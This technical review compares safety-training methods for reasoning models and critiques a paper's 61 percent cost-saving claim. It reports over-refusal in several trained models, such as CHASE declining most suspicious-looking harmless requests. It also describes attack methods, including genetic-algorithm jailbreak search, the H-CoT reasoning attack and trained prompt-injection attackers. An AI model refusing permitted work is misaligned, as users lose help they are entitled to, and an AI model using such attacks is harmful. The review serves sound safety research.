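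The rule is easy to fool. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry you're having trouble" and then gives a recipe for poisonous gas would count as a refusal. A helpful answer that includes "I can't" would lose reward. The published results may contain the same errors, because the researchers applied the same phrase check in their safety tests before using a safety classifier.

### SAVeR²: a judge behind "verifiable" rewards

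Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, also describe their safety rewards as verifiable, but no program verifies them. GPT-4o reads each response to a harmful prompt and gives four grades, each from 0 to 1:

- **Safety reasoning:** the reasoning recognizes what is harmful about the request.
- **Non-maliciousness:** neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful content.
- **Consistency:** the reasoning and the answer reach the same conclusion about safety.
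- **Usefulness:** the answer refuses clearly and offers constructive advice.

Training uses GRPO, and with the default weights the reward is the sum of the four grades. Responses to harmless prompts get three similar grades, which reward the model for concluding that the request is safe and then answering it well. Three of the four grades cover the reasoning as a whole, either alone or with the answer, and the usefulness grade covers only the answer, so none of them scores individual steps.

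Training therefore uses a judge model throughout. The judge, GPT-4o, runs on OpenAI's servers, so it takes no memory on the developer's GPUs, but four rollouts for one harmful prompt need 16 grades. To make the grades more reliable, another model first writes guidelines for each prompt, such as a list of harmful details to look for. These guidelines cut GPT-4o's average error against human grades from 0.16 to 0.10.

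Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge that runs locally in about 15 GB of memory, did nearly as well as GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 97.5 percent on two safety tests after training with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 98.7 percent with GPT-4o, up from 52.6 percent before training. Both trained policies were safer than their judges, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the policies did more than copy them. But recognizing a harmful answer when given guidelines is probably easier than resisting a disguised request, so a policy can surpass its judge without any deeper understanding of safety.

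SAVeR² also tries to stop safety training from damaging mathematics and programming. Each training step computes one update for safety, s, and another for general reasoning, r. If they point in conflicting directions, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

For example, if s is (1, −1) and r is (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and |r|² is 4, so s′ is (1, 0). The correction removes the part of the safety update that would have undone the reasoning update. This guarantee is exact only for very small updates. The correction had a modest effect. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems instead of 93.1 percent.

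The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on eight GPUs, using 1,000 to 3,000 prompts. They dropped the easiest prompts and favored those of medium difficulty for the model being trained. With randomly chosen prompts, training never stabilized.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests. The reasoning column comes from Beyond Safe Answer, a test of whether a model's reasoning handles risks properly. The last column averages results on three sets of harmless requests. A dash means the comparison has no figure.

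| Training | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Sound safety reasoning | General ability | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 24.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 58.8% | 26.1% | – | 2.0% |
| STAR-1 | 89.6% | 45.4% | 61.5% | 35.0% |
| AlphaAlign | 95.2% | 13.0% | 60.0% | – |
| GRPO with a single safety score | 99.2% | 27.3% | 61.8% | – |
| SAVeR² | 98.4% | 77.9% | 64.8% | 47.7% |
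| SAVeR² with harmless prompts added | 95.6% | – | – | 22.3% |

SAVeR²'s advantage is mostly in the reasoning. GRPO with one safety score for the response made answers just as safe on WildJailbreak, although SAVeR² did better on StrongReject. The version of SAVeR² with the best safety results also refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts to the training halved that rate, but the rate was still almost five times the untrained model's.

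AlphaAlign made the model's answers much safer but its reasoning worse, which is consistent with a rule that doesn't assess the reasoning. Its developers had tested it on ordinary chat models, while this comparison used a model already trained to reason at length, so the rule may work better on some models than others.

Rewarding the reasoning also seems to have made SAVeR²'s answers safer. Without the grade for safety reasoning, its share of safe answers fell from 98.4 to 89.6 percent on WildJailbreak and from 99.6 to 93.7 percent on StrongReject. SARA's tests had shown a slight difference in the opposite direction. The results may differ because the experiments removed different things. SAVeR² without this grade still judged the reasoning for harmful content and consistency.

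The method also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 15,000 prompts and 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips. The rate of sound safety reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0 percent and the rate of safe answers from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, while the general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

### Learning from written examples

Imitation does away with scores altogether. Developers collect harmful requests with written reasoning and refusals, often produced by a stronger model, and train the policy to predict each next token of the example. The loss is

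−sum of ln π(next token | prompt and the example so far)

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter policy on written examples takes about 128 GB of memory, with no critic, reference model or scorer. Training is also quick because the policy generates no rollouts. One pass over a thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 48 quadrillion operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 125 trillion operations per second would finish in six to seven minutes. Writing and filtering the examples can easily cost more than the training.

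*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SafeChain and STAR-1 as collections of written examples that cover various harmful topics with detailed reasoning and clear refusals. STAR-1 has just 1,000 or so examples. SafePath teaches the model only to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder and leaves the rest to the model. The survey also cites work in which simple reasoning gave about the same safety results as more elaborate reasoning, so the examples may not need to be long.

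In Sun and colleagues' tests, STAR-1 made the model much safer but led it to refuse 35 percent of the harmless requests, while SafeChain caused almost no over-refusal and hardly improved safety. Zhou and colleagues, who developed SARA, found that SafeChain improved safety more than STAR-1 did on ordinary harmful prompts from the SafeChain dataset. A 14-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 64.0 percent of the time before training, 67.0 percent with STAR-1, 82.2 percent with SafeChain and 84.2 percent with SafePath. The test prompts came from the same source as SafeChain's training data, though the researchers kept the two sets separate. Zhou and colleagues also used a different safety classifier from Sun and colleagues, so the figures don't show which collection is better in general.

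### When the model leaves the examples

During imitation training, the model always continues a correct example. When it answers a real user, it continues its own text, which may already contain a mistake that no example covers, and that makes the next sentence more likely to go wrong. A model with a 2 percent chance of making its first mistake at each sentence would get through 50 sentences without one only 36 percent of the time. Imitation doesn't teach the model to recover from a mistake unless the examples include recoveries.

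An attacker can deliberately cause the first mistake. The table shows how often models gave safe answers under H-CoT, an attack on their reasoning that none of these methods had used in training.

| Training | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% |
| STAR-1 | 14% | 18% |
| SafeChain | 24% | 24% |
| SafePath | 22% | 14% |
| RECAP (reinforcement learning) | 50% | 56% |
| SARA (reinforcement learning) | 52% | 56% |

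Imitation gave little or no protection, while both reinforcement-learning methods more than tripled the rate of safe answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself, including text that went wrong. But RECAP and SARA also started half of their training responses with misleading reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of practicing recovery. Imitation did well in the search-agent tests of COMPASS, where plain fine-tuning had the lowest average rate of harm but reduced factual accuracy.

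### Combining examples with a scorer

Developers often train on examples first and use rewards afterwards, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the policy sometimes shows, and a few examples can produce the first good responses. SAVeR² starts by training on 100 harmful prompts from STAR-1, paired with newly written responses. This step raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score only from 44.0 to 49.7, and the rest of the training raised it to 92.8.

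OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which it used for its o1 and o3 reasoning models, combines the two on a larger scale. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it produces examples:

1. Developers add the relevant written safety policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought and an answer with the policy in view.
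3. A judge model, which can also read the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.
4. The policy model trains on what remains, but sees only the original prompt.

The final examples leave out the written policy, so the model has to learn its content to reproduce the reasoning. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge model rewards answers that correctly comply or refuse. Deliberative alignment doesn't require people to write the reasoning, but it needs a judge model both before and during reinforcement learning.

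Rewarding a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration or building explosives. In a similar case, o3 gave full technical details when the request was phrased like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. AlphaAlign's rule has the same limitation because it labels every prompt harmful or harmless in advance.

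For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this reward with one that depends on what the answer contains. The examples now teach three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score the final answer from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as safer alternatives and a clear explanation for a refusal. Invented scores for the poisonous-gas request show how the formula works:

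| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete recipe | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Outline that slightly breaks the policy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Refusal with advice on safe storage | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

A severe violation gets zero reward, however helpful it is. But a mild violation can get more reward than a bare refusal, which STAIR's formula would not allow. OpenAI relies on the model to find the better option in the last row. Both reward models take only the prompt and the final answer as input, in keeping with OpenAI's policy of not putting direct pressure on the reasoning.

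Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the new training with refusal training in a controlled experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, varying only the type of safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Controlled, refusals | Controlled, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
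|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the controlled experiment, however, the automatic grader found slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit behavior. OpenAI suggests these additional failures were probably minor.

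The experiment shows that scoring the content of an answer works better than scoring the decision to refuse. It doesn't test whether the scores must come from learned reward models, but a phrase check like AlphaAlign's couldn't have produced them, because it can't distinguish a safe general answer from a dangerous detailed one.

### Safety training for Nemotron models

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 1, 2026) describes safety training for Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models. It covers four of the risk areas in guidance that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October for companies using open models. In one example, an analyst at a defense agency asks a model to summarize public reports on a chemical plant accident and then, under the pretext of a training exercise, asks how to cause one.

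In *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), Scale AI explains that every test it built pairs a request the model should decline with a similar one it should complete, which guards against a model that looks safe because it refuses everything. Scale measured performance on both kinds of request before and after training. It reports that each round of training took little computing power and that the models kept their general abilities.

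These results suggest that developers can add safety to a finished model with few resources. They don't show whether a reward model is necessary, because Scale calls the work "post-training", which can mean imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning.

A reward model can be much larger than the policy it helps train. For an earlier NVIDIA model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists a reward model with 235 billion parameters and a policy with about 30 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, the reward model takes 470 GB, nearly as much as the 480 GB the policy would need under the 16-byte rule. If the total also includes a 60 GB reference model, dropping the reward model would save about 47 percent of the memory. NVIDIA used the reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback in general, not only for safety.

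The table below compares the methods by what their training signal judges. None of those with a known signal scores individual steps.

| Method | What is judged | Learned scorer during training | Source of labels or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaAlign | Answer and format | Yes, for harmless prompts | Harm labels from existing datasets; reward model for helpfulness |
| AlphaAlign-Zero | Answer and format | No | Harm labels from existing datasets |
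| SAVeR² | Reasoning as a whole, and answer | Yes, GPT-4o on outside servers or a local judge | Judge model, with guidelines from another model |
| SafeChain | Nothing; the model imitates reasoning and answers | No | Model-written examples |
| STAR-1 | Nothing; the model imitates reasoning and answers | No | Model-written examples |
| SafePath | Nothing; the model imitates a short opening | No | A fixed reminder about safety |
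| Deliberative alignment | Answer | Yes, a judge model | Reasoning model for examples; judge model for filtering and rewards |
| Safe-completion training | Answer | Yes, two reward models | Reasoning model for examples; reward models for scores |
| Scale's Nemotron training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

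## Can adversarial training replace process reward models at 61 percent lower cost?

Adversarial training can make a model much safer without a process reward model (PRM), but there is no good evidence that dropping the PRM cuts the cost by 61 percent. That figure comes from a single paper, whose own tables suggest that most of the saving has another cause. Better-documented studies of adversarial training don't use PRMs either, but they still need learned models to judge responses.

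### Searching for failures and training on them

Adversarial training means finding prompts that make a model misbehave and then training the model to respond safely to them. Finding the prompts is called red teaming. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (Du, 2025) automates both steps and proposes them as a replacement for PRMs.

The search keeps a population of 100 candidate prompts. A genetic algorithm repeatedly selects the most successful ones, then combines and varies them. The algorithm rates each prompt on how often it makes the model misbehave, how serious the result is, whether the prompt also works on other models, how close it stays to the original request, and how much it differs from the other candidates. The search ran for 10,000 rounds on each model.

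The model then trains on the failures for 5,000 updates, starting with the easier ones. The loss is a weighted sum of five parts:

loss = λ₁ × language modeling + λ₂ × robustness + λ₃ × regularization + λ₄ × alignment + λ₅ × usefulness

The language-modeling part is ordinary next-token prediction, and the robustness part covers the adversarial prompts. The regularization part keeps the model from forgetting what it learned before. The alignment part is meant to preserve the model's values and safety limits, and the usefulness part is meant to preserve its performance on harmless tasks. Du gives no formula for any of the five parts and no values for the weights, so other researchers can't reproduce the loss.

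It's also unclear where the judgments used in the alignment part come from. If they come from a learned scorer, the method still uses a reward model, even though it has dropped the PRM. Either way, the search requires some way to decide whether a response counts as a failure. Du's evaluation software uses both rules and machine learning for this.

### The cost figures

Du compares the costs of five methods, two of which use a PRM. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses a reward model that scores whole responses, and Constitutional AI uses feedback from a language model that follows written principles. The last column divides the GPU-hours by the training time to give the number of GPUs that must have been running.

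| Method | GPU-hours | Memory | Training time | Implied GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic PRM method | 1,240 | 128 GB | 18.2 hours | 68 |
| Advanced PRM method | 1,680 | 156 GB | 24.6 hours | 68 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1,450 | 142 GB | 21.3 hours | 68 |
| Constitutional AI | 960 | 112 GB | 14.1 hours | 68 |
| PRM-free framework | 480 | 96 GB | 7.8 hours | 62 |

The headline figure is calculated correctly, since 480 GPU-hours is 61 percent less than 1,240. But ordinary RLHF, which has no PRM, takes 17 percent more GPU-hours than the basic PRM method. Constitutional AI has no PRM either and takes twice as many GPU-hours as the new framework. If the PRM explained the gap of 760 GPU-hours, the other methods without one should also have needed less compute.

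A frozen PRM would also have to score an implausible number of responses to use 760 GPU-hours. Scoring a million 500-token responses with an 8-billion-parameter PRM takes about 18 GPU-hours on GPUs that sustain 125 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 760 GPU-hours is enough to score about 43 million responses. The new framework trains for 5,000 updates of 32 examples each, which is only 160,000 examples.

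A PRM can cost far more if it is much larger than the policy, or if the total includes labeling its training data. When Ding and colleagues ran a large PRM on its own server, the PRM accounted for about 71 percent of GPU time by the estimate given earlier. A saving of 61 percent is therefore possible in principle, but Du doesn't report the size of the PRM, the source of its labels or how often it ran.

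Reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training, and the saving may come mostly from avoiding this. The five-part loss seems designed for examples that the search has already collected. Developers who never used a PRM could make the same change.

The memory figures are also hard to explain. Du credits the lower memory use partly to "the elimination of reward model storage", but memory falls by only 25 percent, and ordinary RLHF uses 14 GB more than the basic PRM method. The table also gives a single figure per method for all five models, which range from 6 to 70 billion parameters, even though at 16 bytes per parameter the smallest policy alone would need 96 GB and the largest 1,120 GB.

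The training times don't match the hardware either. Du ran the main experiments on eight A100 GPUs and some larger ones on 16 H100s, and mentions tests of the system on up to 64, but the training times imply 68. On eight GPUs, the basic PRM method would have taken 155 hours instead of 18.2. Adding the hours each method spent searching for failures, which another table lists, doesn't resolve the mismatch, because the implied number of GPUs then varies from 27 to 39.

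The paper also reports that the finished model is 1.7 times as expensive to run with the basic PRM method, 1.4 times with RLHF and 1.1 times with the new framework. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its size, so a scorer used only in training adds nothing to the cost of running the model. Some other component must be running alongside these models, but Du doesn't identify it.

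### The safety figures

The paper's most prominent safety figure is an attack success rate of 68.2 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the basic PRM method and 42.3 percent for human red teamers. This is the rate at which the search found failures, so a high number is good here, though it would be alarming in a finished model. It's unclear how the PRM method searched for failures, since a PRM scores reasoning and doesn't write prompts.

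Finding more failures doesn't necessarily make the trained model much safer, as Du's tests with parts of the framework removed illustrate:

| Version | Failures found | Robustness score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 68.2% | 82.5 |
| Without the genetic algorithm | 54.3% | 78.1 |
| Without the simulated attackers and defenders | 61.8% | 80.3 |
| Without adaptive regularization | 67.9% | 76.4 |

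Removing the regularization barely affected the search but produced the least robust model. None of these versions includes a PRM, and the paper has no experiment that adds one while keeping everything else the same, so it can't show what developers would lose or save by dropping it.

Du reports better robustness than the basic PRM method on all five models but gives the size of the improvement for only three (15, 18 and 12 percent). Du doesn't report the PRM method's robustness scores, so readers can't tell how safe either set of models was. The paper also describes the models only in general terms, such as "7B GPT-style", and each of the two PRM methods in a single sentence.

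The named tests cover toxic language, bias, adversarial inputs, general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, but none measures over-refusal. A model could therefore have earned a high robustness score by refusing every suspicious request, and the tests would not have shown how many harmless requests it also refused.

### Whether safety training relies on PRMs

Du's premise is that current safety methods rely mostly on PRMs. Du supports this by citing Lightman and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues, but both papers are about mathematics. Du also cites Cobbe and colleagues for the safety benefits of PRMs, but that work is about checking answers to math word problems. For the high cost of PRM labels, Du cites work on human preference comparisons, which don't label reasoning steps.

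Du contradicts the premise in the paper's own review of earlier research, calling RLHF the predominant method of alignment, which matches the survey by Zheng and colleagues. Some safety methods use PRMs, including AURA and one version of STAIR. But most developers who train for safety don't, so a saving measured against PRM methods would not apply to them.

### Better-documented adversarial training

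Four other studies show more clearly what adversarial training needs. Each trains an attacker model alongside the model the training is meant to protect, called the target or defender, and none uses a PRM. The studies use different tests, so the results in the table can't be used to rank them.

| Method | What judges the responses | Reported cost | Harm before and after | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
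| MTSA | Reward model and safety classifier | About 20% more tokens than a simpler method | 41.2% → 18.8% | Reports conflict |
| SEAS | Safety classifier with 8 billion parameters | No GPU-hours given | 62.2% → 7.0% | Stable |
| MACE | GPT-4 | 48 GPU-hours, plus GPT-4 | 65.1% → 8.8% | Up 1.5 to 2.0 points |
| CHASE | Judge models | One 48 GB GPU, time not given | 0.479 → 0.272 (score from 0 to 1) | Answered only 44.4% of harmless test prompts |

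Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, deal with harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several turns of conversation. At a given turn, the target writes two possible replies, and the conversation continues from each of them to its end. A reward model scores the two endings, and the loss is

(gap in implicit reward between the replies − gap in score between the endings)²

If the endings score 0.9 and 0.3, the target learns to prefer the first reply by 0.6. If the current gap is 0.2, the loss is 0.16. The method gives feedback on each turn without a PRM but, like continuation labels, it could give a good score to a harmful reply that the target later takes back.

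MTSA needs 34 percent fewer training tokens than training on only the last turn, but it has to generate additional conversations. Guo and colleagues calculate the overall increase as 17 percent by dividing by the new total, but the usual method of dividing by the old total gives 20 percent. They also report over-refusal inconsistently. In their results table, one model's score for wrongly refusing harmless prompts improves from 0.283 to 0.231, but in the text they report a 5.62 percent increase in refusals.

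*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety classifier to label responses between training rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the target answered each one five times. The classifier labeled all 125,000 responses, and the target then trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, mixed with 7,000 to 14,000 general pairs. No scorer has to be in memory during the DPO updates, but the classifier makes more than 60 judgments for every safety pair that the target trains on.

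The final SEAS model gave harmful answers to 7.0 percent of a fixed set of test prompts, but it failed 74.0 percent of the time against the attacker from the last round of training. The attacker had kept learning too, so a fixed test greatly understates how vulnerable the model is to an attacker that adapts.

MACE gives the most useful cost figure. Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, a revised version of a study from November 2025, trained both an attacker and a defender with about 7 billion parameters in six hours on eight H800 GPUs. GPT-4 graded each response for harmfulness and responsibility from 1 to 10, and the defender's reward was

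½ × (10 − harmfulness + responsibility)

A careful answer with a harmfulness of 2 and a responsibility of 8 scores 8, while a harmful answer with a harmfulness of 9 and a responsibility of 2 scores 1.5. The run took 48 GPU-hours, a tenth of what Du's framework took, even though a learned judge scored the responses throughout. The hardware and models differ, and the 48 hours exclude GPT-4's computation on OpenAI's servers. Still, the result suggests that a learned scorer doesn't necessarily make safety training expensive for the developer.

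The defender's average attack success rate was 8.8 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for the best alternative defense. This measure averages two scores, one from a search for refusal phrases and one from a separate judge, GPT-4o, so part of the improvement could come from more conventionally worded refusals. Li and Song recommend that future work report the two scores separately and give competing methods equal amounts of computing.

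*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how a reward can make a model too cautious. It gave an 8-billion-parameter defender model a reward of 0 for complying with a harmful request and at least 0.55 for refusing it, with more for a well-explained refusal. This reinforcement-learning stage had no harmless prompts, which came only in a later imitation stage. The trained defender answered all 100 ordinary test requests but only 44.4 percent of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, and only 8 percent of those about games and stories. Its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

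Adversarial training can also require more additional memory than dropping a PRM saves. A separate 8-billion-parameter attacker takes 128 GB while it trains, compared with 16 GB for a frozen PRM of the same size. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) avoids this by having one model play both attacker and defender. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) instead adds an evaluator as a third role in the training loop, on the grounds that fixed evaluators are unreliable over the long term.

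*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as web pages to take control of an agent. Training the attacker at frontier scale took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks. In a later exercise with scenarios outside the training data, the attacker succeeded less than 4 percent of the time.

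Whether adversarial training needs a learned judge depends on the kind of failure. A program can check whether a model broke a rule never to reveal a particular PIN. For requests for harmful advice, Wallace and colleagues instead scored how close each response came to a maximally harmful answer.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

A fair test would train the same openly available model in four ways:

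| Training prompts | Without a PRM | With a PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety prompts | Judge scores the answer | Judge scores the answer, PRM scores the steps |
| Prompts from an adversarial search | Judge scores the answer | Judge scores the answer, PRM scores the steps |

The difference between the columns is the effect of the PRM, and the difference between the rows is the effect of adversarial training. Du changed both at once. A fifth run could test whether any scorer has to stay loaded during training by using DPO on pairs that the same judge had ranked in advance.

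In CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues changed only their attacker's prompts, replacing them with prompts from an existing attack method and keeping the same model, settings and tests. The average reduction in harm fell from 43.2 to 28.6 percent, so they could attribute the difference to the prompts. A test of PRMs should likewise start with a fixed set of adversarial prompts. If each model faced its own evolving attacker from the beginning, the training data would differ as well as the scoring.

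The cost of each run should include the search, the judge, the PRM's labels and training, and any calls to commercial models. Researchers should report these separately, since a developer who already has a PRM doesn't pay for its labels again. They should also compare the runs after the same number of updates and again after the same total spending, because a PRM that makes each update slower could still save money if the model needs fewer updates.

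To measure safety, the researchers should train a new attacker against each finished model with the same budget, because the SEAS results show how misleading a fixed test can be. Judges not used in training should rate the answers, and people should check a sample. The tests also need harmless requests that resemble the attacks, so that a model can't score better just by refusing more.

A claim that two methods are equally safe needs a limit on how much worse the cheaper one may be. Suppose the limit is two percentage points and both models have a true harmful-answer rate of 5 percent. Testing each model on about 1,900 requests would then give an 80 percent chance that the 95 percent confidence interval rules out a larger difference. Training each version several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

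The cost claim would hold if the adversarially trained model without a PRM stayed within that limit and cost 61 percent less than the one with a PRM. This would require the PRM to cost about 1.6 times as much as the rest of the training. A frozen PRM the size of the policy adds roughly a tenth to the time of each step, so it would cost far less than that unless its labels were very expensive.
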